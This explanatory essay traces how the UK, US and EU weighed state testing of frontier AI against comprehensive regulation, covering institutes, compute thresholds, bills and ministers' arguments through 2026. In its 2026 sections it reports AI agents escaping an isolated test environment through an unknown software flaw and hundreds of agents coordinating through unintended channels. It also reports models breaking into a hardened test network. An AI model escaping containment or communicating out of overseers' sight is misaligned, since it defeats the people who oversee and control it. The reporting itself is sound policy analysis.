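# Test frontier AI for security risks or regulate AI comprehensively? The arguments governments made in 2023 and 2024

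## What were governments choosing between?

In 2023 and 2024 governments had to decide what to do first about artificial intelligence (AI), which was improving faster than most of them had planned for. OpenAI, an American company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It had about 100 million monthly users by early 2023, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). ChatGPT could do a wide range of jobs, while earlier AI products, such as social media recommendation systems, each did only one.

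Governments could take a testing-first approach, building the capacity to test the most advanced models for security risks and putting off legislation until they knew more. Or they could pass comprehensive regulation, a single statute with binding duties for AI across many sectors and uses. The United Kingdom and the US federal government took versions of the testing-first approach, while the European Union chose comprehensive regulation with its AI Act.

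### Frontier AI

Frontier AI refers to general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of their time. The models that qualify therefore change over time. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, was frontier AI then but is far from it now.

This wording stays close to the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a summit in England in November 2023. The passage, quoted in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), also covers narrow systems, built for one task, if they could do comparable harm. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) acknowledged that the term was contested, and it still is. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) identifies some definitions based on capability relative to other models, some that add a capacity for severe harm, and some based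 on the amount of computing used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any system no more than a year behind the best. The choice matters to legislators because a definition based on danger can be applied only after someone has tested for it.

### How a government tests a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The UK founded a state body for this work, the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US announced its own institute (US AISI), inside the standards agency NIST, also in November 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

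AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes several methods. The quickest is an automated capability test, in which software puts a large set of questions to a model and compares the answers across models, giving a broad but shallow reading. In red-teaming, specialists probe what the model can do and try to break its safeguards, using the automated results to decide where to look. An uplift study compares how far people get with a harmful task using the model and using only existing tools such as internet search. Agent tests give the model tools and let it pursue a goal over many steps. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse.

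Pre-deployment testing means that someone outside the developer runs such tests before release. It depends on the developer's cooperation because nobody else has the model yet.

In a test from May 2024, for example, UK AISI gave publicly available language models a series of hacking puzzles in which the solver must do some technical work to reach a hidden string of text. The string never changes, so a computer can mark the result. The models could write and run code, and they had three tries at each puzzle. The best of them solved more than half of 83 puzzles for high-school students. On 12 puzzles for university students, they sometimes took a file apart and worked out what it did, but otherwise made no progress. Published solutions might have been in the models' training data, so the testers also wrote ten puzzles of their own. The models did about as well on those, so memorised answers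 are unlikely to explain the results.

By December 2026 the institute was testing models on more than school puzzles. It was using a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, but the testers had disabled the models' safeguards. Zorz (2026) adds, in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, that no security team was responding and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended.

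Even a thorough evaluation does not certify a system as safe. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its AI Safety Institute would not designate any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

### Compute thresholds

Testing takes staff and time. UK AISI tested 16 models in its first year. A government therefore needs a way to choose which models to focus on. The usual one is a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

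Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, about a thousand of these chips would take a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A developer that crosses the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The US order required developers above its threshold to tell the government about the training run, how they protected the model, and what their red-teaming had found.

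Regulating by training compute is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing any trade secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so small firms mostly stay out of scope. A capability test has none of these advantages, because it needs a model to test. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and they want it only as a first filter, with evaluations then helping to decide which precautions a model needs.

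A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Ritchie and colleagues write that the EU's threshold covered only a handful of models when negotiators proposed it. By about mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33, including GPT-4 at roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The count is approximate because many of the figures are estimated from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of about two on average, but the growth is not in doubt. Epoch AI concluded that any such rule must either handle a large number of models or raise its threshold over time. Heim and Koessler are less sure whether the threshold should go up or down, since better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing, which is a reason to lower it.

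Another weakness has since become more serious, because developers can now get better results by using more computing power while a model runs, after training has finished. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveys the existing thresholds and finds that none counts this computing power. Other measures are possible, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to the threshold of $100 million in training cost in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

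### Four options and three questions

Governments had four main options, and most of them used more than one.

The lightest option was voluntary testing by a state body. Araujo and colleagues describe the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a mandate covering advanced AI but no regulatory powers. The institutes see unreleased models because companies agree to show them. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that eight leading AI companies agreed at the Bletchley summit to give several governments early access to their models. Such an agreement is a voluntary commitment, a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it.

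A government could also leave AI to the regulators it already had. Britain has regulators for communications, competition, data protection and finance, among other fields, and a government white paper of March 2023 relied on bodies like these to police AI where it was used. Laws against discrimination, for example, apply to a lender's software whether or not it is AI. But a company that trains a general-purpose model may not fall under any regulator until somebody uses the model in a regulated field. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer whom Ritchie and colleagues quote, complained in 2023 of "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator".

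A targeted statute binds only the few developers of the most capable models. Britain's Labour Party promised one before it won the July 2024 election. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that such a law places little burden on the rest of the industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That holds only as long as the law's threshold keeps rising with the technology.

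The last option was a comprehensive statute like the EU AI Act. The Act covers the whole AI market, but its extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations resemble a targeted statute.

These options differ on three separate questions: how many uses of AI they cover, whether the duty is binding, and when it starts.

| Option | How much does it cover? | Is it binding? | When does it start? |
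|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing by a state body | The most advanced models | No | As soon as testers have staff and access |
| Existing sector regulators | Uses of AI within each regulator's field | Existing law is; new guidance on AI usually is not | Already in operation |
| Targeted statute | A few developers of the most capable models | Yes | After a legislature passes it |
| Comprehensive statute | Many sectors and uses | Yes | After longer drafting, then in stages |

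An objection under one heading need not apply to the others. Someone who thinks the EU's law covers too much can still want binding duties for five or ten companies, but may doubt that anybody knows enough to write them yet. Labour, for instance, kept the Conservatives' focus on frontier developers but promised binding duties.

That answer matters for accountability, which means that someone must explain a decision, change it if told to, and face consequences for harm. UK AISI can tell a company what it found, but it cannot order the company to hold a model back.

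The timing of legislation affects regulatory lag, the gap between a change in technology and the rules that fit it. Lag can result from waiting too long or from legislating early and having the rules go out of date, so concern about lag does not by itself favour either course.

### Where testing and law overlap

Governments could therefore both test and regulate. The UK government presented testing as preparation for law. In its 2023 paper on the institute, it called a better understanding of advanced AI the first step, which would then inform the rules. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in October 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate, which left room to regulate later. In February 2024 the government wrote that it expected all countries to eventually want binding measures on highly capable models.

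If no law follows, the same tests become a substitute for one, even though nobody decided that they should. A law can also require testing, as the EU's does for models above its threshold. The EU's AI Office both enforces those duties and evaluates models itself. The US order combined voluntary and mandatory measures. Companies chose whether to work with US AISI, but the order required developers of models above its threshold to hand over the results of their own safety tests.

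The labels also leave out much of what these governments did. "Testing-first" fairly describes how Britain and the United States treated frontier models, but Britain also had sector regulators working on AI alongside the new institute, and the American order covered discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers as well as security.

The remaining disagreement is about sequence. In November 2023 the Center for AI Safety described it as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a government that waits will know more when it acts, but by then the technology has spread and is harder to control. State testing was meant to shorten the wait by helping governments learn faster. The UK, the US and the EU disagreed about how much a government had to learn before it could legislate, and about what companies owed the public in the meantime.

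### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| March 2023 | The UK publishes its white paper on AI regulation. |
| March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. |
| April 2023 | The UK announces a Foundation Model Taskforce. |
| May 2023 | AI company leaders and researchers sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. |
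| June 2023 | The European Parliament adds general-purpose AI to its draft of the AI Act. |
| July 2023 | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House. |
| September 2023 | The UK taskforce becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce. |
| October 2023 | Rishi Sunak gives a speech on AI risk at the Royal Society. |
| October 2023 | Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110. |
| November 2023 | The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. |
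| November 2023 | The UK and the US announce their AI safety institutes. |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators reach a political agreement on the AI Act. |
| February 2024 | The UK responds to the consultation on its white paper. |
| February 2024 | Japan founds an AI safety institute. |
| March 2024 | The European Parliament passes the AI Act. |
| May 2024 | AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. |
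| July 2024 | Labour wins the UK general election. |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force. |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047. |
| November 2024 | The International Network of AI Safety Institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco. |
| December 2024 | UK AISI and US AISI publish a joint pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1 model. |

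## Why did the UK government build a testing institute and decline to legislate?

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), a white paper that placed almost no demands on the companies training the most advanced models. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. Regulators would have no legal duty to do so at first. Ministers expected to create one when Parliament had time, but said they would not if the voluntary version worked.

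The government wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because the risk depends on the use. A chatbot that summarises an article poses different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice. This reasoning is hard to apply to foundation models, the government's term for general-purpose models that developers train on vast amounts of data and that other companies can adapt to many tasks. The term includes frontier AI and many weaker models. The government acknowledged that no single regulator was likely to cover such models, and that a defect in one could quickly affect every product that relied on it. It still called specific action on them "premature", because rules might stifle innovation, slow the adoption of AI and distort the British industry. It also thought it was too soon to change who is liable when AI does harm.

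Researchers did not agree on how foundation models worked, what risks they posed or even what they could do. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, told MPs in May 2023 that the models had surprised even people very close to the field. His evidence appears in *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs.

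The department also assumed that Parliament could act later without much being lost. It wrote that Britain's parliamentary system could reliably pass targeted measures in response to new evidence. It also suggested one binding measure that required little knowledge of how the models behaved. Developers might have to report any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Biden's executive order imposed a duty of this kind seven months later, but Britain did not impose one.

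### A taskforce with £100 million

The white paper also mentioned a Foundation Model Taskforce, the body that later became UK AISI. Its purpose was partly industrial at first. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the government announced an initial £100 million in April 2023 for foundation model infrastructure and AI in public services. By June, when the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair, the taskforce also had a mandate for safety research.

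By July, Sunak thought testing could come before a law, or perhaps delay the need for one. He told a committee of senior MPs that the early stages might only "require us to get in there and do safety evaluation on the models".

In November the taskforce's safety work moved to UK AISI, while the department remained responsible for finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. So when Sunak said in October that Britain had put £100 million into the taskforce, more than any other country had put into AI safety, he was counting money the government had first announced for wider purposes.

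### MPs ask for a small law

In its interim report of 31 August 2023, the Commons committee warned that the white paper's approach already risked falling behind the technology. It accepted that existing regulators were a sensible place to start, because new ones take time to set up. But it wanted "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the parliamentary session opening in November.

The committee's main argument was about timing. That session was the last before a general election, and the committee thought that after the election no new law was likely until late 2025, nearly three years after the white paper. By then businesses might be treating the EU's AI Act as the standard, and Britain would struggle to displace it. This is a fair reply to the department's confidence in Parliament, because a legislature can pass a targeted measure quickly only if it is sitting and ministers give it the time.

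The smallest bill the committee had in mind would only have required regulators to take account of the five principles, a duty ministers themselves expected to need. Writing that duty doesn't require understanding frontier models, so the government's lack of knowledge was a poor reason to delay it. But the duty would have done little about frontier developers, whom no regulator clearly covered.

The King's Speech of 7 November 2023, which listed the government's bills for the session, contained no AI bill, as WiredGov's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023) reported. The government gave its reasons the following February in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the white paper consultation. Many respondents saw benefits in a legal duty on regulators, but the department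 preferred to keep the principles flexible while its approach was still taking shape. It asked 14 bodies, including the communications regulator and the Bank of England, to publish their plans for AI by the end of April 2024, and set aside £10 million to help regulators build expertise.

### Sunak's arguments

The best-known statement of the government's case is Sunak's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given at the Royal Society on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit. It combines several arguments, which do not all support the same policy.

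Sunak did not want to rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". He said they were the only ones testing the safety of their models, did not always know what a model might become capable of, and were competing to build the best one quickest. He added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. A week later, the UK government explained in its founding paper for the institute that such tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, to judge whether a model would help somebody make a chemical weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are hard, and governments do not publish that.

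These are good reasons for a state to test models. If anything, they also favour a law, because a government that doubts companies' own results has reason to want a legal right to check them. Sunak relied instead on the companies' promises of access.

Sunak's case against legislating rested on two other claims. He described a presumption in favour of innovation as a point of principle, and he asked how ministers could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". Testing could reduce that ignorance, but even if UK AISI had told ministers everything they wanted to know about a model, Sunak could still have replied that innovation deserved the benefit of the doubt.

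Not knowing enough about AI is also a stronger reason to hold off on some laws than on others. Ministers in 2023 could not have specified safeguards that reliably prevented misuse, because the government believed determined people could get past all the existing ones. But they knew enough to require developers to hand over a model for testing, or to report how much computing power they had used, as the white paper had suggested. Sunak did not distinguish between these kinds of law in his speech.

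At the press conference that closed the Bletchley summit on 2 November, a questioner asked Sunak whether a non-binding agreement with the companies was enough. In his answer, recorded in LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023), Sunak said that legislation is slow and that governments needed to move faster. He said they also needed to know exactly what they were legislating for, which was why the institute mattered, and that the companies were co-operating so far.

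The argument about time is a good reason to start testing before a law exists, but a weaker reason to put off drafting one. A bill that may take two years should be started early, and UK AISI could have carried on testing while civil servants wrote it. Sunak would presumably have answered that they would not have known what to write. In that case, the argument about time depends on the argument about ignorance and adds little to it.

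He then conceded, as he said everyone would, that "ultimately, binding requirements will likely be necessary", and he wanted those requirements to rest on evidence from testing. From then on, the government and most of its critics agreed that some binding rules would come, but disagreed about when and about how to tell whether the evidence was sufficient.

### An institute without powers

UK AISI was supposed to supply that evidence. The government said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and expected its early tests to cover four areas: AI's potential to help criminals and weapons-makers, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and the loss of human control over AI.

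The founding paper said UK AISI would not be a regulator or determine what the government's regulation should be. It also would not certify models or be responsible for their release.

The government declined to certify models because evaluations may not reveal everything a model can do or show that its safeguards work. In February 2024 the department added that existing techniques might not justify calling any system safe. That is a reasonable view of the science, since someone more skilled or patient may still get dangerous help out of a model after testers fail to. Companies could also have cited a government certificate in their defence when a model did harm.

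If UK AISI found a dangerous capability, it would, "where appropriate", discuss precautions with the developer and work with the rest of the government. Only ministers could decide to do more, and in late 2023 they had not yet explained what would persuade them.

The institute's funding was more secure than its access to models. The government offered to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their models, and the government was still planning to ask them to extend that promise to the institute.

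### The admission of February 2024

In March 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called action on foundation models premature. In its February 2024 response, it made a case for some action. It admitted that regulating AI only where people use it might miss significant risks from highly capable general-purpose models and "leave the developers of those systems unaccountable". It wrote that these developers had the least clear legal responsibilities of anyone in the industry, although their systems carried some of the greatest potential risk.

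The department explained the problem with an invented example. An accountancy firm called Count Your Pennies buys a recruitment tool from a British software company. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, who brings a discrimination claim, and an investigation finds that the tool is biased. The software company had built it on a foundation model that a developer abroad had trained on biased employment records. Under equality law, the accountancy firm would usually be liable, and in limited circumstances the software company would be. The foreign developer was in the best position to prevent the harm but might face no claim.

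Seven frontier AI companies had voluntarily published their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, at the technology secretary's request. But the department also warned that intense competition could weaken compliance with voluntary measures, that companies' commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to manage if more firms learned to build frontier models.

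The government even sketched a targeted law, though it had no plans to introduce one. Binding duties would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The government would identify those models by the computing power used in training combined with tests of dangerous capabilities, and would adjust the thresholds as the technology changed. The duties might include disclosing information about training data, managing risks, and meeting standards of corporate governance.

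The department wanted to wait until "understanding of risk has matured". It warned that acting too soon could produce rules that failed to reduce the risks, went out of date quickly or held back innovation. The warning covered even highly targeted measures, which ruled out the compromise of passing a short law first and extending it later.

### Could anyone check the conditions?

The response listed five conditions in a single paragraph, all of which had to hold before ministers would legislate. The department did not specify what would count as proof, so the table adds the kind of evidence relevant to each condition and who could have had it in early 2024.

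| What the government had to conclude | Evidence that would bear on it | Who could have that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Existing precautions were no longer adequate | Test results and reports of incidents | UK AISI and the developers |
| It had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way | Research on which safeguards and duties work | The department, UK AISI and outside experts |
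| It could not be confident that all relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively | Whether companies kept their promises | UK AISI and the developers |
| Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks | A review of what regulators can do | The department and the regulators |
| Binding rules would greatly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition | Forecasts, or experience with a similar law | Nobody yet |

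All five conditions depended on the government's own judgement or confidence. The department gave no figures or dates and named no outside body to decide whether a condition had been met. A critic could argue that it was time to legislate but could not prove it by the government's standard, and the government or the companies held most of the evidence.

The condition about voluntary measures was the easiest to check, because it covered "all relevant parties" and a single refusal would count against those measures. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, *Governance of AI*, on 28 May 2024. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that UK AISI had been unable to access some developers' models for testing before release, and the committee asked the next government to name any developers that had refused and publish their reasons. If companies had refused,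 the condition was met or nearly met, but the public could not tell which companies were involved.

The department had partly answered the question about legal powers when it wrote that many existing laws and regulators' remits might not deal effectively with these models. It had also promised to review the gaps. In May the committee was still asking for the results of that review, according to *Governing the ungovernable*, by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

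The other conditions were harder to meet. UK AISI could show that a model had a dangerous capability, but whether existing precautions were adequate depended on how much risk ministers would tolerate. Before the department could identify targeted measures, it had to settle a long list of questions it had published alongside the conditions, including which risks a law should address, which models it should cover, and when a model's development might need to be paused. The department planned to publish experts' findings and an update on its own thinking later in 2024, but the Conservatives lost office in July.

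The hardest condition to meet was confidence that a law would work without doing undue harm, because nobody can observe a law's effects before it exists. Ministers could forecast those effects or wait years to see how the EU's Act turned out. A cautious minister could have used this condition alone to put off legislation indefinitely.

The government's approach had some merit. Ministers rarely promise to legislate as soon as a measurement crosses some line, and a fixed trigger could have gone out of date as easily as a fixed compute threshold. By publishing any conditions at all, the department gave MPs something to hold it to, but it did not provide a regular occasion for doing so. The committee tried to fill that gap in May by recommending quarterly reviews of how well the regulation was working, as UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* reported.

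By then the committee was asking for less than it had the previous August. National Technology News' *MPs say government must ‘fundamentally change’ the way it thinks about AI* reported that the MPs supported the current approach and wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if there were gaps in regulators' powers. Parliament dissolved two days after the committee's report came out, so Sunak's ministers never had to respond. The Labour government responded in January 2025 and agreed that AI needed its own legislation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

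### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a peer from the governing Conservative Party, proposed something much closer to comprehensive regulation than anything the Commons committee had asked for. He introduced a private member's bill in the House of Lords on 22 November 2023, two weeks after the King's Speech. IAPP's *UK AI regulation bill receives second reading in House of Lords* describes the bill's two main features as a new AI Authority and a requirement for organisations that develop, deploy or use AI to appoint a responsible AI officer. Private members' bills do not come from ministers and seldom become law without their support.

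Viscount Camrose, a junior technology minister, replied for the government on 22 March 2024. Camrose argued in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) that existing regulators could act at once within their own fields, and that a small central team in the department could coordinate them without a new authority. He said the government needed to know more about the risks and remedies before requiring AI officers, even at the companies with the most capable models. He also opposed a legal requirement to label AI-generated material, because no labelling technology had yet proved workable at scale.

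These replies vary in strength. The point about labelling was specific, and a critic could have refuted it by producing a technology that worked. Camrose was right that requiring every organisation that uses AI to appoint an officer could impose a heavy burden where the risks are small. His objection is less convincing for frontier developers, because a company can put a named person in charge of safety before anyone knows exactly what its models can do. That uncertainty is arguably a reason to appoint one.

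Holmes rejected the claim that the government knew too little. "We know what we need to do," he told the Lords on 10 May, in Hansard's *Third Reading* (2024). His examples were mostly about AI already in use: companies training on the work of artists and writers, and automated decisions in areas where no regulator could offer redress. Sunak was uncertain about what the next frontier models would be able to do. If both men were right, uncertainty about future models did not justify delay on the problems that concerned Holmes. To justify that delay, the government had to rely on its other argument, that existing regulators could cope, and it had not yet published the review that would have tested this.

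Holmes also thought it illogical to hold a summit on the dangers of AI and produce only a voluntary code. He warned that if Britain passed no law, its businesses would follow the EU's for the sake of certainty. This countered one of the government's arguments, since firms that followed European rules anyway would gain little from Britain's decision not to legislate.

Camrose answered that the government did not rule out legislation. He said it wanted to understand the risks in each sector first, and then pass targeted laws rather than blanket legislation. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, complained that the government had lost the lead Sunak had taken the year before. Camrose disagreed and pointed to the summit that Britain was about to co-host with South Korea.

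The Lords passed the bill that day and sent it to the Commons, but Parliament dissolved before it could become law. Holmes reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records. By then Labour was in government and had promised binding rules of its own.

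## Why did Labour promise binding rules in 2024, and what became of the promise?

Labour, then the main opposition party, wanted to turn the companies' promises to Sunak into legal duties. On 2 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit closed, Labour's shadow technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said Sunak had warned the public of risks that "could end our way of life", so it was not good enough for him to say he would not rush. LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023) reports that Labour proposed requiring companies to tell the government before training a model above a certain level of capability, and to run safety tests with independent oversight.

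Labour had picked duties that need little knowledge of which law would reduce the danger. This weakens an answer Sunak could have given, that a danger can be serious even if nobody knows how to reduce it by law. Labour's drafters would probably have had to replace the capability threshold with a compute threshold, which a company can check before training starts.

### A handful of companies

In February 2024, Kyle added a statutory code to the plan. It would replace voluntary arrangements and require AI companies to share their test data, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, a note by Deniston, Edwards and Bond of the law firm Bird & Bird. Labour's election manifesto in June then promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

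Labour's rules would have been a targeted statute, covering only frontier developers. The EU's Act also puts duties on organisations that use AI, such as employers that sort job applications with it. Labour would have left those employers to existing regulators, as the Conservatives had. Developers would have had only to report, test and share the results, and none of these duties would have let a minister stop a release.

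Labour won the election on 4 July. In the King's Speech two weeks later, Keir Starmer's new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. This was vaguer than the manifesto. The press had expected an AI bill, but Deniston and colleagues found none among the bills the government listed, and nothing in the background notes about what the legislation would require. They suggested that ministers might not have had time to work out the details.

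In November 2024 Kyle, by then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate within the next year. The law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn UK AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. Kyle also said the voluntary agreements were working, though a year earlier he had presented them as an inadequate response to a grave danger. If they worked, a law would still protect against a company changing its mind, but ministers could more easily delay legislating.

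### Why the bill did not appear in 2025

Ministers had meant to publish a short bill before Christmas 2024 that would have made companies hand over large models for UK AISI to test. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed it. Citing unnamed Labour sources, the newspaper linked the delay to Donald Trump's return to the White House. It said the government wanted to align itself with the new administration on AI and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

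Publicly, however, the government said it was still committed to legislation, was refining its proposals and would hold a public consultation. The Guardian reported that by June 2025 Kyle was planning a "comprehensive" bill for the next parliamentary session, which would cover copyright as well as safety.

The plan for a wider bill is enough to explain a delay of at least a year. The wish to please Washington and attract investment also fits the timing, but the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot tell how much either concern influenced ministers.

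By widening the bill to cover copyright, Labour gave up an advantage of a targeted statute, which is supposed to be quicker to pass than a comprehensive one. Ministers could have written a testing duty for a few companies without settling whether AI developers may train on copyrighted work, a question that bitterly divided the technology and creative industries. Because they put both in one bill, the testing duty had to wait for a decision on copyright.

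### More evidence in 2026, but still no bill

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI reported incidents in which AI agents, left to work on a task for hours or days, did things their operators had not intended. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the incidents to Parliament on 7 September in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). In one, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant them to have.

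Narayan pointed out that the incidents all happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. He said that existing security practices, along with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented them. Some of the world's best-resourced developers had known about these practices and had not followed them well enough, which is a common reason for making a practice compulsory, though a minister could also conclude that developers need better guidance rather than a new law. Narayan responded with security guidance, a bill on cyber security, and £115 million for work on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving agents.

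The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced a bill to ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

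A minister can oppose banning a technology and still require companies to test it, so refusing a ban did not break Labour's promise. But Narayan's explanation made a smaller bill seem unlikely too. He told an audience at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal.

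John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a prohibition. Narayan's argument also leaves out most of the problem, because copyright law does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities and does little about models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

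Narayan did not rule out legislation. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. On 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" as he announced the security measures described in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government would extend two pilots in which frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in its computer systems. It would also plan for major incidents involving AI agents and consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. Narayan asked developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but he proposed no penalty for those who did.

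In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan defended the emphasis on institutions. He said that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when Britain created inspectors to enforce them. This is a good argument for having UK AISI's hundred or so technical experts. It is a poor argument for leaving them without a law, because the mill inspectors had laws to enforce and Britain has no testing rules for frontier developers.

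Ministers did advance the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mostly regulates organisations that AI might be used to attack. It tightens security rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies, extends them to data centres, and requires the organisations it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties are useful no matter who built the attacker's model, even if anybody can download it. But they do not require frontier developers to show the government anything before releasing a model.

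The bill may have come closer to doing so in October. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had tabled a clause letting it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If so, ministers were seeking stronger powers than Kyle had proposed. But the Prime Minister's Office mentioned no such power when it described the bill five weeks later, and ministers' statements since then suggest they were not seeking one.

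### Burnham's four guardrails

UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he asked them to publish their letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They worried that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. Anthropic, for example, had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. The institute had also found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone, which had once doubled every eight months, was doubling in under five by February. The strongest models since then had improved even faster, according to Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

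De Zoete and Burnikell concluded, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This came close to meeting the first condition the Conservatives had set in February 2024 for legislating, that existing precautions were no longer adequate.

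Burnham told senior MPs on 30 November that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He called for international agreement on four guardrails, listed in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it.

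When Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, he hopes to get its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". Meanwhile, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences.

Much of this resembles what Kyle had proposed, without the legal force.

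| Subject | Labour's proposals, 2023 and 2024 | Burnham's government, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Companies must report before training above a threshold | Companies should be open about what they know |
| Safety tests | Companies must run them, with independent oversight | UK AISI offers to evaluate models |
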